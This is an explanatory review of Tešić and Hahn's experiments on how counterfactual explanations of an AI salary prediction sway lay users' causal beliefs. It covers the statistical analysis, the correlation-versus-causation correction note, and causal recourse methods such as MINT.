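# Tešić and Hahn's study of how counterfactual explanations of AI predictions change users' causal beliefs

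## Why a counterfactual about a model is not a fact about the world

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions* (*Patterns*, December 2022), Marko Tešić and Ulrike Hahn of Birkbeck, University of London, asked whether explaining an AI system's prediction can change what ordinary people believe about cause and effect. They ran two online experiments with a total of 364 participants, who had to advise a friend, Tom, on how to earn more. Some participants learned that an AI system had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom, and read explanations of the prediction, for example that the system would have predicted £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant. People who read these explanations were more willing than others to recommend things like the office plant as a way to earn more. The effect was smaller when participants read a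 short note that AI systems learn correlations and that correlation is not causation.

The study is part of research on explainable AI (XAI), the methods that give people reasons for an AI system's predictions or decisions. The sentence about the plant is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the inputs would have had to differ for the model to give another prediction. Tešić and Hahn call the change in participants' beliefs unjustified, and the reason is how predictive models work and where such explanations come from.

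### How a counterfactual explanation is computed

A predictive model is trained on records of past cases. Each person's record holds a set of features, X (education, sector, hours of sleep), and an outcome, Y, such as salary. Training adjusts the numerical weights inside a function f to make the total error, the gap between its predictions and the actual outcomes, small. Most training procedures also add a penalty for complexity, known as regularization, so that f does not simply memorise the data. The trained function then predicts the outcome for a new person from their features. Any feature that lowers the error is useful for prediction, whatever the reason it is associated with the outcome.

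The standard recipe for explaining one of these predictions comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Training holds the data fixed and searches for good weights. The recipe turns this round: it holds the weights fixed and searches for a different input. Given a person's features x and a desired output y′, it looks for the input x′ that minimises

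λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The squared term is large when the model's output at x′ is far from the target, y′. The other term, d, measures how far x′ is from the person's real features, x. λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the search raises it step by step until the output is close enough to y′. The result is the nearest input that gets the desired prediction, and the explanation is the list of differences between x and x′.

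Finding the nearest input requires a way to compare changes in features with different units, such as years of schooling and pounds of income. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies in the data. Minimising this sum also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short enough to read. In a demonstration on law students' grades, a cruder distance produced a counterfactual in which a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 had 8.4 instead. The better distance gave more sensible results, such as that one student would have got an average predicted score with an entrance-exam result of 34.0. For a black student, however, the closest input had both a higher exam score and a different race.

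That last result serves only one of the two main uses of counterfactual explanations. It helps people understand the model by showing that its predictions depend on race. It does not provide algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what a person can do to get a better decision from an automated system. Wachter and colleagues intended counterfactual explanations for both uses, and also to give people grounds to contest a decision. Part of the attraction was that a company could serve all three purposes without disclosing how its model works.

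*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) still describes existing work as typically considering only one type of counterfactual, the "closest" alternative input with a different outcome.

### Prediction and intervention

The sentence about Tom's office plant supports a claim about the model, namely that f returns a higher salary if the entry for "office plant" in Tom's record is changed and every other entry stays the same. Anyone with access to f can check this by running it again. The sentence also suggests that Tom's actual pay would go up if he bought a plant. Rerunning f can't test this, because buying a plant is an intervention, which changes the feature in the world rather than its value in the model's input.

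The difference is easy to miss with loans, because the model's output more or less is the decision, so an applicant who can change the prediction gets the loan. Tom wants a higher salary, and a higher prediction would not give him one.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledged this limit. Their definition requires all other variables to stay constant, and they state that the method uses no causal model, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build and to explain to lay people. They borrow an analogy from the philosophy of knowledge. Someone may trust a person for being a Capricorn, and it is then true that they would not trust that person if the birthday were different. Such statements describe someone's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality".

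An invented example shows how much the two claims can differ. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people earn a high salary, and that 40% of them rent a penthouse, compared with 5% of the other 800.

| | High salary | Lower salary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents a penthouse | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Does not | 120 | 760 | 880 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The chance of a high salary is 80 in 120, or 67%, among penthouse renters and 120 in 880, or 14%, among everyone else. A model that uses only this feature will classify 840 people correctly if it predicts a high salary for renters and a lower one for the rest, compared with 800 if it predicts a lower salary for everyone. If Tom does not rent a penthouse, the counterfactual explanation is that the model would have predicted a high salary if he had rented one, which is correct as a statement about the model.

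Now suppose that all 1,000 people move into penthouses, and that where people live has no effect on what they earn. The same 200 still have high salaries, so the share stays at 20%, but the model predicts a high salary for all 1,000 and is wrong about 800 of them. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) uses the notation of causal inference to distinguish the predictive model from the causal model of the world. In that notation, P(high salary | penthouse) is 67%, while P(high salary | do(penthouse)) is 20%, where "do" marks a value that somebody has set by intervention.

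The same four numbers in the table could also come from a place where penthouse tenants meet rich neighbours and get better jobs through them, and there the advice to move might be sound. The model and its explanation would be identical in both places, so telling them apart requires information from outside the model.

The penthouse in the invented example is an anti-causal feature, meaning an effect of the predicted outcome. Tešić and Hahn give such features as one of three reasons not to read explanations of predictions causally. Another reason is that some features are heavily engineered. Data scientists often combine or transform raw measurements before training, and a column that blends, say, a dozen items of spending into one score may have no clear causal connection to anything. There is also no obvious action that would change the score by the amount in the explanation.

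Their remaining reason is regularization, a penalty on model complexity. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated data on 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so they knew the true effect of every feature on whether a customer renewed. They trained a model to predict renewal and examined it with SHAP, a tool that scores how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Advertising spend ranked among the top three features, although its true effect was zero. It correlated with two things that did drive renewal, how much a customer used the product and how recent the last upgrade was, and regularization favours one feature that summarises several causes over the causes themselves. A user who reads such a model causally will therefore spend money on something useless and overlook what would have worked.

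Unlike the penthouse example, the simulation also illustrates the effect of a hidden common cause. Customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, because people who need a product use it heavily, and so find and report more of its faults. Their need for the product was missing from the model's data. The same hidden cause reversed the sign for discounts. The simulated sales staff gave larger discounts to customers who seemed likely to leave, so the model associated larger discounts with fewer renewals, though the true effect of a discount was slightly positive. Dillon and colleagues worked with attribution scores, not counterfactuals, but the mistake is treating f as a causal model, and a counterfactual from the same f would be open to the same mistake. "Had this customer reported more bugs, the model would have predicted renewal" is true, but it is a bad basis for trying to increase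 renewals.

Even a model that used only real causes would not be safe to act on. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out that intervening on one feature can change others, and an explanation that holds those others constant will then be wrong about the result of the action.

### Why people may draw the causal conclusion anyway

That difficulty is central to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019), which lists several conditions that must hold for these explanations to help anybody. The first is that a change in a feature value maps clearly onto an action in the real world. It often seems to, as when people told to reduce their lines of credit know to cancel a card. But Barocas and colleagues argue that people know this because they already have an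 implicit causal model connecting actions to features, a model the explanation does not contain.

Their main example is a lender whose model uses income and length of employment. An applicant learns that he would have got the loan with a higher income. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment resets to zero, and he may be refused again even at the income given in the explanation. If he stays and waits for a raise, his length of employment grows along with his pay, and a smaller increase than the stated one may be enough. The explanation describes a change in income alone, but both of these options also change his length of employment.

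Barocas and colleagues focus mostly on the step from actions to features, and Tešić and Hahn extend the argument to the step from features to outcomes. They argue that an explanation meant to guide action should incorporate a causal mechanism. The great majority of algorithms that generate counterfactuals have none, although some recourse methods include causal models. So readers who take a counterfactual as advice must supply the mechanism themselves.

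There are psychological grounds to expect people to readily treat a counterfactual about a model as a causal fact about the world. McCloy and Byrne (2002), in *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, propose that somebody who hears "if he had jumped, he would have caught the ball" keeps two possibilities in mind: he jumped and caught it, or he did not jump and did not catch it. He catches the ball only in the possibility where he jumps, which looks like a causal link. In Tom's case, the two possibilities are a plant with a high salary and no plant with a low one. People don't think of high earners without plants, who would break the pattern. They can also easily forget that the counterfactual only describes what "the AI system would have predicted".

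Tešić and Hahn cite an experiment by McCloy and Byrne as evidence that counterfactuals affect causal judgments. McCloy and Byrne asked 367 students to imagine being an Olympic runner who sprains an ankle the day before a race. The runner chooses an established painkiller with known side effects over a newer drug, feels sick and tired on the day, and misses a bronze medal by a tenth of a second. Students then rated, from 1 to 9, how far the choice of drug had led to the failure. The average rating was 5.25 among students who read nothing about the newer drug's effects on other athletes, 6.23 among those who read that it had caused them no side effects, and 4.26 among those who read that it had caused the same side effects.

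This is weaker support than it first appears. The students who gave high ratings had learned something about the newer drug that made it reasonable to blame the choice more. A counterfactual about a salary model offers no comparable evidence about plants. When McCloy and Byrne had students complete an "if only" thought, regardless of what they had read about the other drug, causal ratings did not rise. The average was 5.23, against 5.67 for students who completed no such thought, a difference too small to be reliable. The researchers were unsure why, but one possibility they suggested is that the open-ended task let students think about other events, such as the accident in training, while the rating concerned only the drug. Tešić and Hahn's explanations don't allow this, since each one names a single feature and the questions that follow are about that feature.

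In the review *Counterfactual Thought*, Byrne (2016) calls counterfactual and causal thoughts "clearly entwined" but adds that their content often differs. When a drunk driver hits a man who is driving home by an unusual route, people name the drunk driver as the cause, but their "if only" thoughts are about the route because they are looking for something that would have prevented the outcome. Byrne also reports that people who imagine how things could have gone better form more intentions to act accordingly than people who imagine how things could have gone worse. This link to intentions may matter more for Tom's case than the link to causal judgment, because "If Tom had owned an office plant" has the form of a thought about how to do better next time, and Tešić and Hahn measured willingness to recommend an action.

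It is less certain that counterfactual wording affects causal beliefs more than factual wording does. Mandel (2003), in *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments*, had people think either about what someone could have done to change an outcome or about what that person had actually done to bring it about. In three experiments, the two instructions did not differ reliably in their overall effect on causal judgments. In the first, where 192 students recalled a personal conflict, the factual instruction had the stronger effect when the conflict was recent. Mandel sees "if only I hadn't left late" and "given that I left late" as two ways of framing much the same thought. If that is right, an AI system that told Tom his predicted salary was low *because* he had no office plant might mislead people as much as one that gave a counterfactual explanation.

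## How the experiments measured the change in causal beliefs

Tešić and Hahn compared people who read counterfactual explanations with people who read no explanation. They did not test a "because" version of their explanations.

### The set-up of Experiment 1

The 93 participants in the first experiment came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies. All were native English speakers living in the UK or Ireland, 74 were women, and their average age was 37. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated their familiarity with the things that affect salary at 3.9 on average, and their familiarity with AI systems that make predictions at 2.8. Tešić and Hahn randomly divided them into three groups, which did not differ reliably on either rating.

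Everyone read about Tom's request for advice, and what came next depended on the group:

- The control group (30 people) read that a range of factors are related to a higher salary, and nothing about AI.
- The AI prediction group (31 people) read that they had found an AI system, entered Tom's details and got a predicted salary below £30,000, a threshold close to the UK median in 2020. They also read that they did not know how important each factor was to the system.
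- The AI explanation group (32 people) read about the same system and the same prediction. In place of the remark about importance, they got a counterfactual explanation for every factor.

Participants then considered nine features in random order. Tešić and Hahn made up the list for the experiment rather than taking it from a dataset. They wanted some features that seem to cause a higher salary (an advanced degree, the choice between the public and private sector), some that seem irrelevant (a smart watch, an office plant) and some that look like effects of a high salary (expensive clothes, expensive haircuts, a rented penthouse). The other two were hours of sleep and several skiing trips a year. The explanations for all nine had the same form as the one about the office plant.

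For each feature, participants gave three ratings on sliders from 0 to 100. The expectation rating was their answer to whether employees with the feature would also have a higher salary. They then rated their confidence in that answer. For the action rating, they said how far they would recommend that Tom adopt the feature "with the hope of increasing his salary". Some action questions asked them to assume that Tom had the time and money, so they would not give a master's degree a low rating because it is expensive.

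Tešić and Hahn used the action rating to measure causal belief, and the expectation rating to rule out another reason that action ratings might change. An explanation might only convince people that plant owners earn more. If they then confused prediction with causation, they would recommend plants more strongly, but their expectation ratings would also rise. Tešić and Hahn instead predicted that hearing about the AI system and its prediction would change expectations, and that adding the explanations would raise the action ratings without changing expectations any further. The confidence rating was meant to separate people's certainty from their view of how predictive a feature was, and the researchers made no prediction about it.

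### Results and replication

The main test, Kruskal-Wallis, ranks all the ratings and calculates a number, H, that grows as the groups' average ranks move apart. For action ratings, H was 27 (p < .001), where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups do not really differ. In pairwise tests, the explanation group gave higher action ratings than either of the other groups, while the prediction and control groups did not differ reliably (p = .74). As predicted, expectation ratings in both AI groups differed from those in the control group, but not reliably from each other (p = .36).

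Tešić and Hahn report these results as statistical tests and plots, without group means, so their text does not show by how many points on the slider an explanation changed ratings.

The plots show that participants distinguished between the kinds of feature. Degree and sector got high ratings for both expectation and action, and the plant and the smart watch got low ratings for both. For expensive clothes and the penthouse, expectation ratings were higher and action ratings were generally low, so participants mostly saw that renting a penthouse is a sign of a good salary but is unlikely to raise it. The explanations did not reliably change action ratings for degree and sector (p = .12), but the groups differed on the other seven features (p < .001). Tešić and Hahn suggest that the control group already rated degree and sector so highly that the ratings had little room to rise. That may be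 right, but two features also provide less data than seven, and Tešić and Hahn report no test of whether the effect was smaller for these two.

In both experiments, action ratings for the features with the weakest perceived link to salary (watch, plant and haircut) were always highest in the explanation group. Tešić and Hahn therefore predict that the effect will be at least as large in domains people know little about, where most associations will seem weak to begin with. Nobody appears to have tested this directly. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* reports four experiments covering familiar and unfamiliar domains, but the participants judged how helpful the explanations were and predicted the AI system's decisions, neither of which measures beliefs about what causes what in the world.

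Experiment 2 had 271 participants in six groups, three of which also read a note about correlation and causation. The other three groups repeated Experiment 1 with the same materials, with 46 people in the control group, 44 in the prediction group and 46 in the explanation group. The p-values below come from the appendix to the preprint by Tešić and Hahn, who corrected them for the number of comparisons.

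| Groups compared | Expectation, Exp. 1 | Expectation, Exp. 2 | Action, Exp. 1 | Action, Exp. 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control and prediction | .03 | .001 | .74 | < .001 |
| Control and explanation | .002 | < .001 | < .001 | < .001 |
| Prediction and explanation | .36 | .31 | < .001 | .02 |

The last column does not match the text of the article. There, Tešić and Hahn give p = .02 for the difference between control and prediction, citing the appendix. In the appendix table, that comparison has a p-value below .001, and .02 belongs to the comparison between prediction and explanation. Someone most likely copied the number from the wrong cell. All three differences are significant either way, so the article's stated conclusion holds, but the table affects how the results should be read in two respects.

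The prediction alone had a clear effect on advice. People who learned only that an AI system used these features and predicted a low salary for Tom were more willing to recommend the features than people who had heard of no AI system. At least part of the shift towards action therefore doesn't need a counterfactual. Experiment 1 showed no sign of this effect of the prediction alone.

The study's main claim depends on the comparison between prediction and explanation, which came out weaker the second time, even with 90 people instead of the 63 in Experiment 1. Results from small samples often weaken this way. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, explain that a small study can detect only large effects, so the effects it does find tend to be overestimates.

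In Experiment 1, the explanation group gave lower confidence ratings than the control group, and Tešić and Hahn speculated that irrelevant or anti-causal features had made people doubt the AI system. The difference did not replicate in Experiment 2, where the two groups were about equally confident, and the researchers withdrew the idea.

### How many observations the tests counted

Tešić and Hahn enlarged the second experiment because they had calculated an effect size of η² = .03 for the first. They describe this as relatively small and Experiment 1 as underpowered, meaning that it had too few participants to detect such an effect dependably. The number is hard to reconcile with the test results. For a Kruskal-Wallis test the usual formula, which appears in rstatix's *Kruskal-Wallis Effect Size*, a help page for the statistics software R, is

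η² = (H − k + 1) / (n − k),

where k is the number of groups and n is the total number of observations. With H = 27, three groups and 93 participants, η² is 25/90, or .28. That is twice the conventional threshold for a large effect, which is .14 according to Fiel Peres, in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*. The H values for expectation and confidence don't lead to .03 either, since they give .11 and .16. But each participant rated nine features, which makes 837 action ratings, and with n = 837 the formula gives 25/834, or .03.

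The match suggests that the tests treated all 837 ratings as independent observations. This inference rests on one reported number, and the analysis code that Tešić and Hahn posted online would confirm or refute it. If it is correct, the p-values are probably too small, because each person gave nine ratings, and someone who rates one feature high is likely to rate the next high too. Makin and Orban de Xivry include this error among their ten mistakes, since a comparison of groups should use the person as its unit, not the single answer. Taube, in *Observations by a statistical watchdog*, describes the same error in a study that interviewed people three times and counted every interview as a new person.

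Tešić and Hahn first used a linear mixed-effects model, which avoids the problem by giving each participant their own baseline. They dropped it because its residuals, the gaps between the model's values and the actual ratings, did not follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution the method assumes. Knief and Forstmeier (2021), in *Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils*, argue for the opposite choice. They simulated data from ten distributions, many of them severely skewed, and counted how often a standard model found an effect that was not there. This rate should be 5%, and with 100 data points it stayed between 3.7% and 5.8% for every combination of distributions. They consider independence of data points probably the most dangerous assumption to violate, and recommend the mixed model as the standard tool even when data are not normal.

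A rough calculation shows how much could be at stake. If a test pools nine ratings per person, it understates the variance of a group's average by a factor of about

1 + 8p − f,

where p is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between people, and f is the share that comes from differences between features. The f has a minus sign because the pooled test counts the gap between a degree and an office plant as noise, although every group rated the same nine features, and this makes the test more cautious. Suppose that p is 20% and f is 40%. The factor is then 2.2, and the H of 27 in Experiment 1 shrinks to about 12, which still has a p-value of only about .002. The .02 for prediction against explanation in Experiment 2 would rise above .1. These shares are invented, but they show that the first experiment's overall result could easily survive a correct analysis while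 the replication of the key comparison might not.

### Whether the ratings isolate causal belief

The claim that explanations changed causal beliefs, and not just beliefs about correlation, depends on two non-significant differences in expectation ratings (p = .36 and .31). Tešić and Hahn interpret these results as showing that reading the explanations does not change expectations further. But a small study can miss a real difference. In Experiment 1, the explanation group also differed more from the control group than the prediction group did (p = .002 against .03), which is consistent with a small additional rise in expectations.

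A related problem is the inference from "action changed significantly and expectation did not" to "action changed for a different reason". As Makin and Orban de Xivry point out, a significant result next to a non-significant one does not show that the two effects differ; only a direct comparison can do that. Such a comparison could test whether people who gave a feature the same expectation rating were still more likely to recommend it after reading an explanation. Every participant gave both ratings for every feature, so the data would allow this test, but Tešić and Hahn do not report one. In their favour, the expectation scale was sensitive enough to separate both AI groups from the control group in both experiments, and neither experiment found a significant difference in expectation between the AI groups.

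Another difference is that the expectation question is about employees in general, while the explanation and the action question are about Tom. A participant who concluded that a plant would make a difference for Tom in particular could raise the action rating without changing the expectation rating.

The action rating measures advice, which depends on more than causal belief. An office plant costs a few pounds, so a friend might recommend one even if it had only a very small chance of helping. Telling participants to assume that Tom has the resources partly addresses this, but the instruction did not appear with every question. Some participants may also have felt that they were supposed to use the explanations, because the story had them look for an AI system to help Tom, gave them an explanation for each feature, and then asked for a recommendation. Tešić and Hahn argue that the measures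 were appropriate because the ratings differed as they should between kinds of feature. The penthouse, for example, scored high for expectation and low for action. The ratings do therefore capture something about causation, but a rise in them after an explanation is not necessarily purely a rise in causal belief. Participants described their reasoning in a text box at the end of Experiment 1, which might have helped to separate belief from compliance, but the article contains no results from these answers.

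### What the explanation group learned

Tešić and Hahn attribute the difference in action ratings to "CF [counterfactual] explanations alone". Adding these explanations did make a difference, at least in the first experiment. But the experiments can't show that the counterfactual form was responsible, because no group received another type of explanation, such as a list of the features that most influenced the prediction. Later studies have made such comparisons.

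The explanations also contained information that the prediction group did not have. People in the prediction group knew that the system used office plants, but not whether a plant counted for or against a high salary, and they had read in the instructions that the importance of each factor was unknown. The explanation group learned that a plant counted in favour and was enough on its own to change the result, and they learned the same about the watch, the haircut and the other features. This could happen if Tom was only just below the threshold, but participants could reasonably have concluded that every one of these features carried a lot of weight. A sentence without a counterfactual, such as "the system gives a lot of weight to owning an office plant, and counts it in favour of a higher salary", might have had the same effect.

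Real counterfactual explanations often change several features at once. Tešić and Hahn expect these to affect causal beliefs less than the one-feature explanations they used, because earlier research suggests that simple explanations influence beliefs more. They add that complex explanations may take longer to process and leave people less satisfied, so adding complexity would be an awkward way to protect readers from a wrong conclusion.

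### Whether the change was unjustified

Tešić and Hahn call the change in beliefs unjustified because a counterfactual about a model is not a causal fact about salaries. But a correlation is still some evidence of causation, and learning of one can justify a modest change in belief. Hahn had reviewed the relevant research a few years earlier in *Causal argument* (Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker, 2017). That review reproduces a classification of the arguments people give for causal claims, based on a large collection of everyday texts. Appeals to a mechanism made up 78% of the cases, but the classification also includes statistical covariation and the comparison of a fact with a counterfactual. It lists common causes and mix-ups of cause and effect among the reasons for qualifying a causal claim.

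Some invented numbers show how a modest change can be reasonable. Suppose that someone thinks there is a 2% chance that office plants raise pay. If they do, an AI system trained on salary data is 90% likely to treat plants as a sign of a high salary. If they don't, it is still 30% likely to, perhaps because companies that pay well also decorate their offices. On learning that the system does treat plants this way, the person should raise the 2% to

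(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 0.058,

or about 6%. That is almost three times as high, and still a poor reason to expect a raise from buying a plant. For a penthouse the change should be smaller, since everyone already knows why well-paid people live in them.

Tešić and Hahn can answer this objection with the expectation ratings. If the explanation group believed in the correlations no more strongly than the prediction group did, then stronger evidence of correlation cannot justify its greater willingness to recommend the features. However, this answer is only as strong as the two non-significant results it relies on, and it does not apply to the rise in willingness from the control group to the prediction group in Experiment 2, where expectations also changed. The experiments also had no correct rating to compare people's ratings with, because the features did not come from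 a real dataset. Simulated data with known causes, like the subscription customer data used by Dillon and colleagues, would allow researchers to measure how far people's advice goes beyond what the evidence supports.

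## What the correction note changed, and other remedies

About half of the participants in Experiment 2 (135 of 271) read the note about correlation and causation. Tešić and Hahn predicted that the note would lower action ratings in the group that read explanations. They made no prediction about its effect on the other groups, or on expectation and confidence.

### Where the note came from

The idea for the correction note came from research on correcting misinformation and on tobacco health warnings. The closest precedent is an experiment on science news in *Correcting Statistical Misinformation About Scientific Findings in the Media* (Irving, Clark and colleagues, 2022). News stories often present correlation as causation, and readers often accept this. Seifert and colleagues found that 63% of participants accepted a causal claim on correlational evidence alone, according to *Numerate people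 are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*.

Irving and colleagues had 129 people read an invented news story in ten short messages. The fourth message claimed that watching television for more than 3.5 hours a day causes faster cognitive decline. For about half of the readers, the ninth message corrected this claim. It said that the study's lead author had found only a correlation, and that it was equally plausible that cognitive decline leads people to watch more television, or that a third factor such as age plays a role. The other readers learned only that the author was unavailable for comment. Everyone then answered five open questions about the story. Readers who got the correction still wrongly gave 0.78 causal answers on average, about half the average of 1.5 among the others. Most participants had a university degree, but only two-thirds could explain the difference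 between a causal and a correlational link.

Tešić and Hahn wrote three versions of their note:

- The control group read that correlation does not imply causation, and that factors can be highly correlated with a higher salary without causing it. This version did not mention AI.
- The prediction group read that AI systems learn correlations, and that the factors this system uses do not necessarily cause higher salaries.
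- The explanation group read the same text as the prediction group, plus a sentence saying that the explanations, too, are about correlations the system has found and not about what actually causes a higher salary.

Participants first saw the note on a separate page in the introduction and were reminded of it before they answered the questions. They therefore read it before the first explanation of a feature, whereas Irving's readers got the correction after the false claim. In that respect the note was more like a warning on a cigarette packet than Irving's correction was.

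The correction note also lacked alternative explanations for the correlation. Irving and colleagues had deliberately included these because people tend to hold on to a complete but wrong account until they get something to replace it. For Tom's penthouse, the replacement would be that well-paid people can afford one. Somebody would have to know the right explanation for every feature and write it out. Tešić and Hahn's note can be written without that knowledge, so a company could attach it to any predictive model.

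### What the note changed

The table compares people who read the note with people in the same kind of group who did not. The p-values are again the corrected ones from the preprint's appendix.

| Effect of the note in | Expectation | Confidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | .33 | .08 | .63 |
| Prediction group | .68 | .28 | .39 |
| Explanation group | .59 | .28 | .01 |

The note lowered action ratings in the explanation group, as Tešić and Hahn had predicted, and had no other reliable effect. It makes sense that expectation ratings stayed about the same, because according to the note, people with these features may well earn more, but readers shouldn't conclude that the features are the reason. If the note had simply made people distrust the AI system, their expectations would probably have fallen too.

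After reading the note, the explanation group gave action ratings that did not differ reliably from the prediction group's, whether or not that group had read one (p = .63 for both). Their ratings did differ from those of both control groups (p < .001 without a note, p = .002 with one), and the plots suggest that they were still higher. The note therefore removed roughly what the explanations had added, but not the influence of the AI system and its prediction. Participants in the prediction group who read that AI systems learn correlations were also still more willing to recommend the features than control participants who had read a note (p = .003).

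Tešić and Hahn conclude that the note reduced the effect to the level found in groups that saw no explanations. This is true of the prediction groups, but a difference remained from the control groups, which also saw no explanations. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since a correlation is weak evidence of a cause and the control groups had not heard of a system that had found correlations.

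It is less clear that the note counteracts explanations in particular. To show this, the researchers would need to test for an interaction, meaning that the note lowered ratings more in the explanation group than in the other groups. Tešić and Hahn report interaction tests for participants' familiarity with salaries and AI, but none for the action ratings. A p-value of .01 in one group and .39 in another does not show that the note's effect differed between them. Even a clear interaction could arise either because the explanation group had more to correct or because it read a longer note. The earlier doubt about treating each person's nine ratings as independent also applies here. Under the invented shares used to illustrate that problem, the .01 would become about .08.

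The study's conditions also made the note more likely to work. Participants read a reminder that the factors need not cause a higher salary and then rated whether Tom should adopt one of them in the hope of a higher salary. Some may have given lower ratings because they could see which answer the researchers wanted. A real user might see such a note once, on a page they skim, and decide what to do weeks later. Tešić and Hahn did not test whether the effect lasts. Nor did Irving and colleagues, who cite a meta-analysis in which corrections worked better when researchers measured beliefs immediately than when they waited at least a day.

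Finally, the note applies equally to every feature, which is a problem because an advanced degree probably does raise pay for many people. A good correction would make participants less willing to recommend an office plant without discouraging them from recommending a degree. Tešić and Hahn report that action ratings in the explanation group were lower with the note for almost all features, but they report no separate test for degree and sector. If the note also discouraged people from recommending those, it reduced some bad advice but made participants too cautious.

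### Advice computed from a causal model

A correction note is meant to change how people read an explanation, not the explanation itself. Another approach is to change the explanation by computing it from a causal model of how a person's features affect each other. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) proposed one such method, MINT, which looks for the smallest set of interventions that would lead to the desired decision. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reviews MINT and identifies its underlying procedure as abduction, action and prediction.

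Suppose a lender approves anyone whose income and savings total at least £50,000, and each person's savings equal a quarter of their income, plus or minus an amount specific to that person. An applicant with an income of £32,000 and savings of £6,000 is £12,000 short.

1. Abduction works out what is particular to this applicant. A quarter of £32,000 is £8,000, so the personal amount is −£2,000.
2. Action sets income to a new value, I, and leaves the personal amount alone.
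3. Prediction recalculates the savings that follow from the new income, I/4 − £2,000, and adds them to I. The total reaches £50,000 when I is £41,600.

An ordinary counterfactual explanation would hold savings at £6,000 and give the applicant a target income of £44,000. The causal version gives a target £2,400 lower, because a higher income would also increase the applicant's savings. This solves the problem Barocas and colleagues raised, that changing one feature can alter another.

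But it doesn't solve Tom's problem. The causal model in this example connects the features to each other, and the goal is still to change the output of the lender's model. If a salary model predicts higher pay for people who rent penthouses, renting one is a real action that would change the prediction, so a method with this goal could recommend it. Giving Tom sound advice would require a causal model that includes salary and the things that affect it. Anyone with such a model could use it to calculate how renting a penthouse affects his salary, and would not need an explanation of the AI system's prediction.

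Even the more modest version needs knowledge that is often missing. MINT requires the full causal model, which includes a graph of which features affect which and the equations that determine by how much. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), Karimi and colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full model, so they looked for actions that are likely to work given only the graph. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes their two methods. One assumes a particular kind of random noise in the equations and averages over many possible versions of them. The other makes no assumptions about the equations and estimates the average effect of an action. In experiments on synthetic data, their recommendations were more reliable than those from methods that treat an incomplete causal model as certain.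 But someone still has to supply the graph, and researchers were still working on what to do when it is in doubt as of *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (November 2026).

### Alternatives to a single counterfactual

In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos question whether advice should take the form of a counterfactual at all. In three experiments with about 100 people each, participants played career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. A simple model judged each student on four skills, rated from zero to five stars. Participants chose up to four courses, each worth one extra star, for the student to take over the next three semesters. They earned a bonus if the new application succeeded, and a larger one if the student could reapply sooner.

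The counterfactual explanation showed one set of star ratings that would have got the student the internship. Upadhyay and colleagues compared it with reason codes, which listed the three most important skills in order. They also tested feature attributions, which showed the importance of each skill as a bar, and a pair of counterfactuals. The model had no information about the course timetable. In some tasks, the timetable allowed a student who followed the explanation to reapply after two semesters. In others, following the explanation took three semesters, although different courses would have worked in two. In each cell of the table, the second number is the result for reason codes in the same experiment.

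| Explanation compared with reason codes | Applications accepted | Semesters needed, suitable timetable | Semesters needed, unsuitable timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 |
| Feature attributions | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 |

A single counterfactual led to no more successful applications than a list of skills (reason codes), and it delayed students by almost half a semester when the timetable was unsuitable. Most participants followed the counterfactual closely, even when that made the student wait. Two counterfactuals raised the success rate considerably but caused the same delay, unless one of them fit the timetable. Nevertheless, about three-quarters of participants in each experiment preferred counterfactuals to reason codes, and they often praised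 counterfactuals for being specific.

These results support the idea that people treat a counterfactual explanation as an instruction. They don't show that reason codes would prevent false causal beliefs, because the task gave people no chance to form one. Taking a course really did improve a student's skills, and the model's decision was the outcome the student wanted. In Tom's case, a list that put "office plant" among the most important factors might be just as misleading as the counterfactual.

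### Correcting misreadings in conversation

Another possible remedy is to wait until someone misreads an explanation and then correct that mistake. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, began by interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI system that had turned down a request for a higher credit limit. All nine understood that a counterfactual explanation listed changes that had to happen together. But seven also thought that the features on the list had mattered most to the original decision. This does not follow, because a perfect payment record could contribute more to a score than anything else and never appear in a counterfactual, since it cannot be improved. Four inferred from the direction of a suggested change whether the applicant's current value had helped or hurt, and one assumed that going further in the same direction would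 keep having the same effect.

Showing participants other kinds of explanation alongside the counterfactual did not reliably correct such mistakes. Neither did a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. One person read a feature importance attribution and still believed the features in the counterfactual were the important ones.

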